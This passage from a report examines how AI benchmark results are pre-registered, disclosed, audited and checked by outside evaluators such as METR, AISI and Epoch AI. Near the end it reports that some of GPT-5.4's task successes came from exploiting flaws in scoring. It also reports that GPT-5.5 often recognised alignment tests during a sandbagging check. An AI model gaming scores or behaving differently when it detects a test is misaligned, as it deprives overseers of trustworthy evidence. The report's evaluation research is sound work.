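| Attempts and budget | Attempts per item, reasoning effort, limits on tokens and time | Add attempts until Model A leads |
| Main metric | One per benchmark, such as the share solved at the first attempt | Switch to a majority vote |
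| Faults | How unfinished items count, and which errors justify a repeat | Repeat only the disappointing runs |
| Headline claim | How the scores combine, and which result would overturn the claim | Choose the claim to fit the scores |

The list of benchmarks is probably the most important thing to pre-register. Suppose Models A and B are equally good, and each has an even chance of leading on any of 20 independent benchmarks. The chance that Model A leads on at least six is about 98%, so its developer can almost always publish a table of six benchmarks on which it wins. If the developer had registered all 20, readers would see that the other 14 results were missing or unfavourable.

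A form with fixed entries would also be easier to check than a research plan. Claesen and colleagues struggled to compare plans with articles because authors changed their terminology between the two. A program could compare the benchmark name, number of attempts and metric on a registered form with the published ones.

### Runs that came before the plan

Because benchmark runs are cheap, a company could find its best setup in private before registering it, and the registration's time stamp would not reveal this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, states that it was registered before its preprint appeared. This alone would not show whether the plan came before the analysis.

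Registering a study after analysing its data is not always deceptive. *The N250 event-related potential as an index of face familiarity*, a study of brain activity, states plainly that it was registered after the analysis. The journal had accepted it without seeing the results, which kept the editors' preferences out of the decision, but the researchers already knew the results when they registered it.

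For a benchmark, the harm depends on why the chosen setup did well in private testing. Suppose the company tries 12 equally good prompts, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 12 scores will be about 3.3 points too high on average. If the company registers that prompt and runs the test again, the new run is independent, so this bias disappears. But if the prompt happened to suit the particular test items, it will suit them again, and the company would need new items to remove that advantage.

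An outside tester could register the plan, keep the items private and agree with the developer in advance to publish the score whatever it is. The developer could still practise on similar items, but it could not choose a setup based on its score on the real items. This arrangement comes closest to a registered report, which has the strongest evidence in its favour. It still requires trust in the tester, who may depend on the developer for money or access.

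Outsiders can also register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a team that first tried 11 configurations on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026, the team registered its datasets, configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and criteria for which future models would qualify. It then tested the six qualifying models released later. Nobody could have run the analysis on those models before the registration date. A developer can't offer quite the same assurance, since it has working versions of a model long before release, but it could register its benchmark list before training ends.

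Carro and colleagues suggest letting reviewers request changes to the plan as another deterrent. A company that had secretly finished its tests would then have to repeat them under the revised plan. Even small changes could make the secret runs useless as final results, though the company would still have learned from them.

A company that doesn't want competitors to learn about a launch from a public register could publish only a hash of its plan, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Changing one word of the plan would change the code, so when the company later publishes the plan, anyone can confirm that it is the original. But the company could file ten different plans this way and reveal only the one that matches its results. To prevent this, the register would have to show how many plans each company has filed and publish all of them after a set period.

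### Changes and exploration

Developers often adjust a model until the last days before launch, so a plan tied to one snapshot may be out of date before the tests finish. The plan can instead include a rule for changes to the model, for example that the company will repeat every registered test or label the scores that come from an earlier version. If something unforeseen happens, the company can file a dated amendment with its reasons. Readers will want to know whether the company had already seen the scores, because an amendment made beforehand is less worrying, like a change to a clinical trial made before unblinding.

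Engineers also need to explore, because they learn what a model can do by trying prompts and tools that nobody thought of in advance. A strict plan could stop them from finding a dangerous ability. *PREP-Eval* allows this exploration. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying from the start which tests will guide development and which the team will save for the finished model. Engineers can then experiment freely on the first set and report anything unexpected from the second as an unplanned finding next to the registered score.

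*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a similar proposal for other kinds of machine learning, warns that choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. Benchmark registration mostly avoids this problem because the company commits to how it will test the model, not how it will build it.

Time may be a bigger obstacle. Carro and colleagues consider their protocol a poor fit for tests on very short deadlines, which are common in product launches, and for routine tests whose methods are already standard. All six phases would be excessive for a benchmark that a company runs on every model. But companies can report routine tests selectively too, and the seven-entry form would take much less work than the full protocol. A company that releases several models a year could keep one standing plan and file only the changes for each launch. If it dropped a benchmark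 on which its last model had done badly, the change would be on record before the new scores came out.

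## Audits of what AI developers disclose

Hardly any developers register their tests in advance, so readers mostly depend on what developers choose to report afterwards. Between October 2025 and October 2026, five research teams each compared what developers had published with a list of what they should report, much as medical researchers have scored papers against CONSORT. They found that developers nearly always publish scores and usually say something about how they ran a test. But developers rarely give enough detail for anyone to repeat the test, and almost never report how much it overlaps with the training data.

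### Three reports on chemical and biological tests

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what a model report should contain |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test relates to, the results that would confirm or rule it out, a sample question |
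| Construction and grading | Number of items, answer format, how people or a model graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing budget |
| Performance | Average or maximum score, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the testers recruited the people, or the reason for having none |
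| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, evidence that would have overturned it, time allowed for interpreting results before release |

Some criteria are alternatives that depend on whether people or a model grade the test, and on whether the test has a human baseline. Counting only one set from each pair of alternatives leaves 23 criteria. A report partly satisfies a criterion if it contains certain minimum elements, and fully satisfies it if it also contains most elements on a longer list.

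Reed and colleagues applied these criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts independently assessed each test in the o3 and Claude 4 reports, and one analyst assessed each test in the Gemini report. The three researchers then settled the final ratings together and gave the companies a chance to object. They did not publish how often the analysts agreed, and all three had helped write STREAM.

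Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met for at least one test in the three reports, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met for any test. These totals overstate how well any single report did because they combine the best parts of all three. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

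The seven unmet criteria include a sample question, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers could fill many of the other gaps by copying one another's reporting practices. For the virology test, for example, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error.

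Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's chart, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is much more useful for judging the model's danger than knowing that it beat its predecessor. The virology comparison is uneven, however, because the human experts took that test in its harder format.

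Three reports can't represent the whole industry, and other companies probably did worse, since some had published no report for their main model. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the scores may be out of date.

### A form that accepts "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields that a developer would attach to each score:

- **Strata:** the score for each subgroup of items, such as rare diseases in a medical test.
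- **Elicitation budget:** the harness and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.
- **Contamination controls:** a separate entry for each of the five routes by which answers can reach a model. The options are "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" and "not applicable".
- **Regeneration:** whether other people can generate fresh items or have only the existing ones.

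A developer that enters "unknown" should say whether nobody could find out, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. The rules for entering "controlled" are strict. In an example adapted from the form's documentation, the testers marked acquired contamination as "controlled" after switching off the network and reviewing the transcripts. But they had not monitored whether the agent broke out of its test environment, so under the rules the entry becomes "unknown".

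Angulo and colleagues' pre-registered audit measured how much of this information developers and researchers already publish. Two outside coders examined 41 documents, 38 of which count towards the results. They looked only at the first capability score in each document's main text, even if a later test was better documented. The results therefore describe typical disclosure rather than the best disclosure, which Reed and colleagues' totals describe.

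| Fully reported | System cards (12) | Benchmark papers (19) | Third-party reports (7) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by subgroup | 0% | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| Elicitation budget | 0% | 21% | 14% | 13% |
| Direct contamination | 0% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temporal contamination | 0% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Distributional contamination | 0% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
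| Acquired contamination (21 documents where it could occur) | 0% | 0% | 14% | 5% |
| Regeneration | 0% | 21% | 0% | 11% |

Some detail of elicitation appears in 92% of the documents, including all 12 system cards, but only five documents give a complete account. The average system card gives one of the five details the form requires. 79% of the documents contain nothing about direct contamination. A form with fixed entries would help developers complete their partial accounts of elicitation, but many may first have to check for contamination or admit that they haven't.

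Angulo and colleagues predicted that system cards would report elicitation more often than benchmark papers. Instead, benchmark papers reported it more often, by 21 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 42). The zeros for system cards are limited evidence, because with 12 documents the true rate could still be more than 20%, and the 12 came from only four organisations.

### A hundred thousand scores in one database

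Reuel and colleagues drew up a reporting framework for Evaluation Cards from 52 papers and interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. They also wrote software that fills in the cards from public sources, so developers do not have to complete another form. By June 2026, their database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

One measure is whether an entry includes the minimum settings needed for a rerun. Every entry needs the model's randomness setting and the maximum length of its answers. If the model works as an agent, the entry also needs the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lack at least one of these settings. The other 3.5% may still be impossible to repeat exactly, because the measure doesn't cover details such as the hardware.

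An empty field does not prove that the testers kept the setting secret, because the software copied many results from leaderboards and may have missed settings stated in a separate paper. The 96.5% also seems to describe leaderboards more than developers, since results from the developer alone made up only about 15% of the total even in agent tests, where they were most common.

A smaller comparison is more informative about developers. It covers the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which the database had results from both the developer and an outside party. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to rerun the benchmark, while the outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

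Reuel and colleagues also measured how complete each benchmark's wider documentation was. The median benchmark had three of 28 fields filled in, or 10.7%. But the software had found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had no description. Reuel and colleagues argue that any platform using the same sources would show the same gaps. That is probably true, but a reader who opened the benchmark's original paper might find much of the missing information. The median for the 211 matched benchmarks would be a fairer measure of how well their creators document them.

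### Overlap between the training data and the test

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data to whistleblower protection. Twelve of the companies published tests of their main model's capabilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

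In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the same indicators to 41 releases of models that anyone can download. They looked only at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. None of the 41 met the indicator on overlap, although 14 came with substantial access to the training data and code.

Both teams used the same strict criterion, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Islam and Zaman gave no credit to developers that had measured overlap for only some of their benchmarks. Angulo and colleagues were more lenient, giving full credit for any specific check, a canary string or a genuine held-out set, but only two of 38 documents qualified. Developers therefore seldom address overlap even under a lenient definition, but the finding that none do depends on the strict one.

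Islam and Zaman mainly wanted to know whether developers keep disclosing what they disclosed before. They compared each release with the previous one in ten model families, which gave 24 comparisons. The disclosure score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Later releases lost credit 38 times for something an earlier release had disclosed and gained credit 28 times.

DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 over six releases. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and the share of training data from each, but its later reports described them only in broader terms. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, although the newer release included three new items and omitted three earlier ones, including the amount of computing used for the final training run.

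These results do not establish a general decline. If rises and falls were equally likely, 17 changes would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 6 about a third of the time. Islam and Zaman also assessed the documents available in 2026, so developers had more time to add to those for older models. GPT-5.6 drafted the coding. Both researchers then checked every entry, but one after the other, so they could not measure how often they would have agreed independently.

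An item could count as lost even if the developer had deleted nothing, because Islam and Zaman accepted an earlier description only if the developer stated that it still applied. They recommend that each new report identify which earlier descriptions remain valid and which have changed. This would often take a single sentence. It matters for benchmark scores because a search for test items in one model's training data may provide little information about a successor trained on different data.

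### The fall in the Transparency Index

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. The two years are not directly comparable, although Wan and colleagues describe the drop as a deterioration. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

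Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit information fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This affects how much the public learns, because companies had used their 2024 submissions to publish information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the first time. One company that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer.

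Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points and two, IBM and Writer, gained. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. But nobody can tell how much of the 17-point decline came from less disclosure and how much from harder questions.

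The Index also shows how easily auditors can overlook a disclosure. For six companies that did not submit information, the researchers searched for it themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed for 8. An audit that relies on one search may therefore list information as undisclosed when the search missed it.

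### Whether two readers would agree

Anyone who enforces a disclosure form has to decide whether an entry is complete, and two people may decide differently. Angulo and colleagues measured this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the coders' agreement with what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Angulo and colleagues used a version that gives partial credit when two codes are close. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded some documents again, kappa between the old and new codes was 0.84, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main explanation for the disagreements.

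Kappa can be misleading when a disclosure is very rare. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination in 79% of documents, but kappa was 0.00, because two people who enter "absent" nearly every time would agree about as often by chance. A related statistic that is less sensitive to this problem was 0.89. The coders could evidently agree that the information was missing, but they had almost no opportunity to show that they would recognise a good disclosure.

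The results for elicitation are more worrying, since the coders gave the same code in only 48% of documents. In 11 documents, one coder thought the harness was identified and the other did not. For acquired contamination, 10 of the 18 remaining disagreements were about whether the item applied to the test. For scores by subgroup, the published figure is 39% because one of the researchers settled the disputes. It could have been from 14% to 51%, depending on which coder the researcher sided with in each case.

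Angulo and colleagues consider elicitation reliable enough for outsiders to code, because the alternative statistic was 0.63, just above their threshold of 0.6. That may be adequate for research, but a regulator would need better agreement before imposing a penalty. A company fined for an incomplete entry could point out that another trained reader might well have accepted it.

The Transparency Index had more consistent scoring, with its two scorers agreeing on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. If each gave a point about 31% of the time, roughly the average score before companies responded, they would agree on 57% by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.75, compared with 0.46 when Angulo and colleagues pooled all their items. The Index's scorers had an advantage over outside coders because they belonged to the team that wrote the indicators. Their decisions were also easier because each answer was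 yes or no.

This suggests that an enforceable form should consist of small factual questions. Two people are more likely to agree on whether a report states the number of attempts than on whether it describes elicitation "in sufficient detail", as STREAM requires. Experts can use the broader question when they review a report, but it is a poor basis for a fine. Angulo and colleagues found some support for simpler questions in an unplanned analysis. When they combined "partly reported" and "fully reported", the pooled kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.56.

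Having developers fill in the form themselves would also help. A developer knows which harness it used and whether the agent had web access, while the coders had to infer this from documents written for another purpose. Nobody has measured how consistently developers would complete the form.

### Comparing the five audits

| Audit | Sample | Information about how the testers ran the model | Overlap between training and test data |
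|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM comparison | 3 model reports | Full details in none | Not covered |
| Transparency Index | 13 companies | Code and prompts from 2 | Adequate disclosure from none |
| Evaluation Cards | 50,461 database entries | All the minimum settings in 3.5% | No separate figure |
| Four-field form | 38 documents | Complete in 13%, mentioned in 92% | Direct contamination covered fully in 5%, mentioned in 21% |
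| Pretraining study | 41 model releases | Not covered | Full disclosure from none |

Averaging these percentages would make no sense because an entry in Evaluation Cards is one score, while one model report may contain dozens of tests. Some people who worked on the Index also contributed to STREAM or Evaluation Cards, so the teams may share assumptions about what developers ought to disclose. But the teams used very different samples and definitions, and none found that developers routinely publish complete information on either subject. That general finding is therefore more reliable than any of the individual percentages.

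None of the five teams could check whether the disclosures they found were true, so a developer that ran ten attempts and reported "single attempt" would get full marks.

The teams also didn't test whether readers judge models better when they have this information. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues "it's huge" how much time the cards save, but a reader can save time and still draw the wrong conclusion. In a simple experiment, researchers could give half of a group of buyers only the scores of two models and the other half the scores with a completed form. If the two models were allowed different numbers of attempts, the researchers could count how many buyers in each group still ranked the models.

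### The developers' reasons for omissions

System cards did poorly partly because they have limited space. Angulo and colleagues accept that a card covering dozens of tests cannot describe each one fully, and they attribute the missing detail to the format rather than to concealment. McCaslin and colleagues add that many teams contribute to these reports under intense time pressure. But a developer could publish the settings in a separate online file, where it would need to state only once any settings that all its tests share.

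Developers may also want to keep some information secret. Reed and colleagues suggest that details of elicitation could be commercially valuable or help people misuse the model. According to Wan and colleagues, copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data. Anthropic, for example, settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The risk of lawsuits is a good explanation for not naming data sources, but a weaker one for not reporting what share of test items appeared in the training data, because a developer can publish that figure without naming any source.

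IBM received every available point for transparency about training data and other resources, which shows that a company can disclose them. But IBM's main model cost only about $10 million to build, and IBM advertises trustworthiness to business customers. A frontier company probably has more to lose and less to gain from the same disclosures.

Hazardous content is a good reason to withhold some test material. Anthropic tested Claude on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and publishing them all could help someone make such a weapon. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed, and using attestations for other sensitive details. Some developers already share more with government institutes than they publish, so outsiders may have seen information that a public report omits. However, few benchmarks contain hazardous content, and those that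 test school mathematics do not.

Other omissions fit none of these explanations. Some of the reports left out the number of questions in a published benchmark or the scores of human experts. Reed and colleagues note that a developer could copy either from the benchmark's own paper. These omissions look more like the gaps in medical manuscripts that authors filled once a checker pointed them out.

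## Repeat tests and inspection by third-party evaluators

To find out whether a developer's disclosures are true, someone outside the company has to repeat the test or look at the records of the original runs. Outsiders now do both, but have checked only a small share of published scores, and the most thorough checks need the developer's permission.

### Four kinds of outside check

An evaluator can rerun a public test without the developer's help if customers can use the model and the report gives the settings. A matching score confirms that the released model performs about as advertised. It doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised the test items will score well on every run.

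In a held-out test, the evaluator uses items the developer hasn't seen, so a high score is better evidence of ability. If the test concerns a dangerous ability, the developer usually has to switch off the model's safeguards, since the model might otherwise refuse to answer.

An evaluator who inspects the developer's runs sees logs, transcripts, discarded results and perhaps training data. Without this access, outsiders usually can't find out how many prompts the developer tried before it picked one. In an attestation, the evaluator reads material that the developer withholds from the public and states whether the public report describes it fairly.

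| Check | Access needed | Question it can answer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of a public test | The released model and the developer's settings | Does the model get roughly the published score? | It may have trained on the items |
| Held-out test | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Can it solve items the developer hasn't seen? | It may have trained on similar items, or the evaluator's setup may be poor |
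| Inspection | Logs, transcripts, discarded runs, training data, staff | What did the developer try, and what did it leave out? | The developer may not have kept or shown every record |
| Attestation | The withheld material and the public report | Is the public account fair? | Readers can't check the evaluator's judgement |

Evaluators often need both repeat tests and inspection. Epoch AI tested the released o3 on FrontierMath and got a different score from OpenAI's, but only OpenAI's records could have explained the gap. Researchers found Meta's 27 private variants in the Arena's data, and rerunning tests on Llama 4 would not have revealed them.

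An attestation covers only the questions that the evaluator agreed to answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of one report, so it could compare what the public would see with what Anthropic had removed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a February 2026 report that relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. This time, METR did not review whether omitting that evidence was appropriate. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed both reports could easily assume that it had made the same check each time.

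### When two testers get different scores

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the Evaluation Cards database had results from only one party. Readers can therefore compare results from different parties for only about 900 pairs. The single reporter is usually an outside leaderboard. In safety tests, only 0.8% of results come from the developer alone.

When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores often differed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of such scores, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. They also report a difference of that size in only 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but that figure probably includes many pairs whose reporters used different metrics, so the scores can't be compared directly. The 52% is therefore the better guide to how often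 organisations disagree when they claim to measure the same thing, although the 181 groups are not a random sample of published scores.

A difference of more than 5% does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. Suppose two testers each run a model once on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, and the model has an 80% chance of solving each question on any attempt. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points over 20% of the time, even with identical settings. The 5% threshold doesn't account for this variation, and it is the same for every benchmark, although a 5-point difference on 30 questions means much less than one on 3,000.

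The testers may also have used different settings or different versions of the model. Changing the scaffold alone can shift a score by 10 points or more, so one honest tester can easily get a score above the threshold while another gets one below it. Where both a developer and an outside party reported a score, the developer's entry included none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and the outside party's entry usually included few of them. A reader who notices a difference will therefore rarely have enough information to explain it.

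With the developer's help, an evaluator could find out in stages why its score differs from the developer's. It would first repeat the test with the developer's exact model, harness and settings, and check whether the new score matches the developer's within a margin agreed beforehand. If it does, the evaluator can replace one element at a time with its own until the gap reappears. If it doesn't, the likely causes are an undisclosed setting, a changed model or an error in the original score, and the evaluator would need the logs to tell which.

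### ARC Prize, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

Three organisations produce many of the outside scores that news reports quote. One of them, ARC Prize, relies on donations and runs the companies' models on an unpublished set of its puzzles. It calls this set semi-private because the companies' servers receive the items during the test. ARC Prize runs the test itself when it verifies a score, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so it can report the harness and the cost.

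Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute funded mainly by grants. It runs models on public benchmarks and on FrontierMath, a benchmark for which OpenAI commissioned and owned most of the original problems. An evaluator can be independent of AI companies in most of its work and still have a conflict of interest over one benchmark, so it should disclose the funding for each test separately.

The company Artificial Analysis runs the same set of tests on each new model and combines the results in an index. It also sells subscriptions and research to businesses, including AI companies. Truong and colleagues warn in general terms that an organisation that designs and runs private tests while also selling access or advice may shape the tests to suit paying clients or affiliated models. They recommend keeping the test items private but publishing the benchmark's design, including what it is meant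 to measure and the evidence that it does so. Outsiders could then at least see whether the choice of tasks favours a particular client.

All three can usually test the version of a model that customers get, which would have prevented much of the confusion over o3 and Llama 4. But none routinely sees a developer's discarded runs. Their verification shows that an outsider obtained a score under stated conditions, but it doesn't show that the developer reported its other results fairly.

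### A hacking test with a setup error

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results of its hardest test of hacking ability, in which a model has to compromise a simulated company network without human help. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in earlier networks, but not in this one. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

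| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

This was a held-out test, so neither a leaked answer nor OpenAI's choice of results explains the scores. AISI also disclosed three conditions that limit what can be concluded from the scores: OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

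If all three models had the same extra access, the test was still too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two newer models are still clearly better at hacking. But the results overstate how easily the newer models could break in from an ordinary starting point, and only repeating the test on a corrected network would show by how much. Outsiders would probably never have discovered the error, because they can't inspect a private network.

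The five hours in the headline come from a single run, which was about three times as fast as the median. Success in all 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, and it doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other networks. For GPT-6 Astra, readers need to know how many runs did not finish, and why. If two runs did not finish and both would have failed, the success rate would be 85%.

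Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, about a week before the launch. An evaluator that tests a model before release should find out whether the developer changed it afterwards. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

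### Evidence that only METR saw

METR had much deeper access at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. To estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Such an estimate is a broader claim than a score on one test, but benchmark scores supplied much of the evidence METR could publish.

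METR found that an index combining the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

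Readers can't see most of the evidence behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing. But METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different estimate, and the public couldn't judge between the two.

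The inspection resolved an ambiguity in Anthropic's public August report, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

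That limit matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, a view nobody could have reached by rerunning a benchmark.

Many people accepted METR's estimate despite the redactions, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it led many to expect faster progress. A few weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify. This objection is weaker for benchmark scores,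 because an evaluator with the logs can determine without much judgement whether a developer made one attempt per item or ten.

### Conditions for a credible check

The value of an outside check depends on what the evaluator could see and publish, and on who paid for the work. Evaluators have often left these details out of their reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the evaluation's context. Each feature received 2 points for a comprehensive description, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the developer or client chose the evaluators and who paid them.

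Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (METR, AISI and Apollo Research), and all seven scored zero for integrity. Only three reports scored above zero, and all three came from developers. The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the work, so an evaluator with no conflict of interest would still get zero if it didn't say so.

| Condition | What the evaluator should state |
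|---|---|
| Funding | Who paid, any free computing or equipment, and any shares or other ties |
| Publication rights | Whether the developer could veto or redact the report, and whether any conclusion depends on what it removed |
| Time | The dates of access, the computing budget, and what there was no time to test |
| Model version | The exact version, which safeguards were active, and whether customers get the same model |
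| Reasoning and logs | Whether the evaluator saw full records or summaries, and how many it examined |
| Held-out items | Who could see or record them, and whether the evaluator will use them again |

METR's 2026 assessment handles funding much better than the earlier reports. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that it had received free tokens, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise, should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The last condition is hard to meet in full because an evaluator who needs a company's internal data always depends on that company for access.

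Third-party evaluators' publication rights have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers disclosed both. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

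Evaluators therefore need the right to disclose redactions. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. An earlier METR evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 had less serious redactions. Sato, who works at METR, listed them as further details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato confirmed that none had affected the conclusions. Readers can treat these two reports very differently only because METR explained whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

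Evaluators also need enough time and computing power. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI hacking test in which performance rose by up to 59% when the budget grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still rising at the end. When performance is still rising, OpenAI wants evaluators to describe the score as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at $100 each, a success costs about $2,000, which a determined criminal might consider cheap.

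Access to reasoning and transcripts can substantially change an evaluator's conclusion. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When people reviewed the runs, they found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the task or its scoring, which the scores alone would not have shown. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

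Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from the model or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it apparently wasn't hiding its abilities. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it believed the threat was real.

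In its playbook, OpenAI also asks evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing. To find the most a model can do, they should use the strongest realistic setup. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness or a standard set chosen beforehand. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount.

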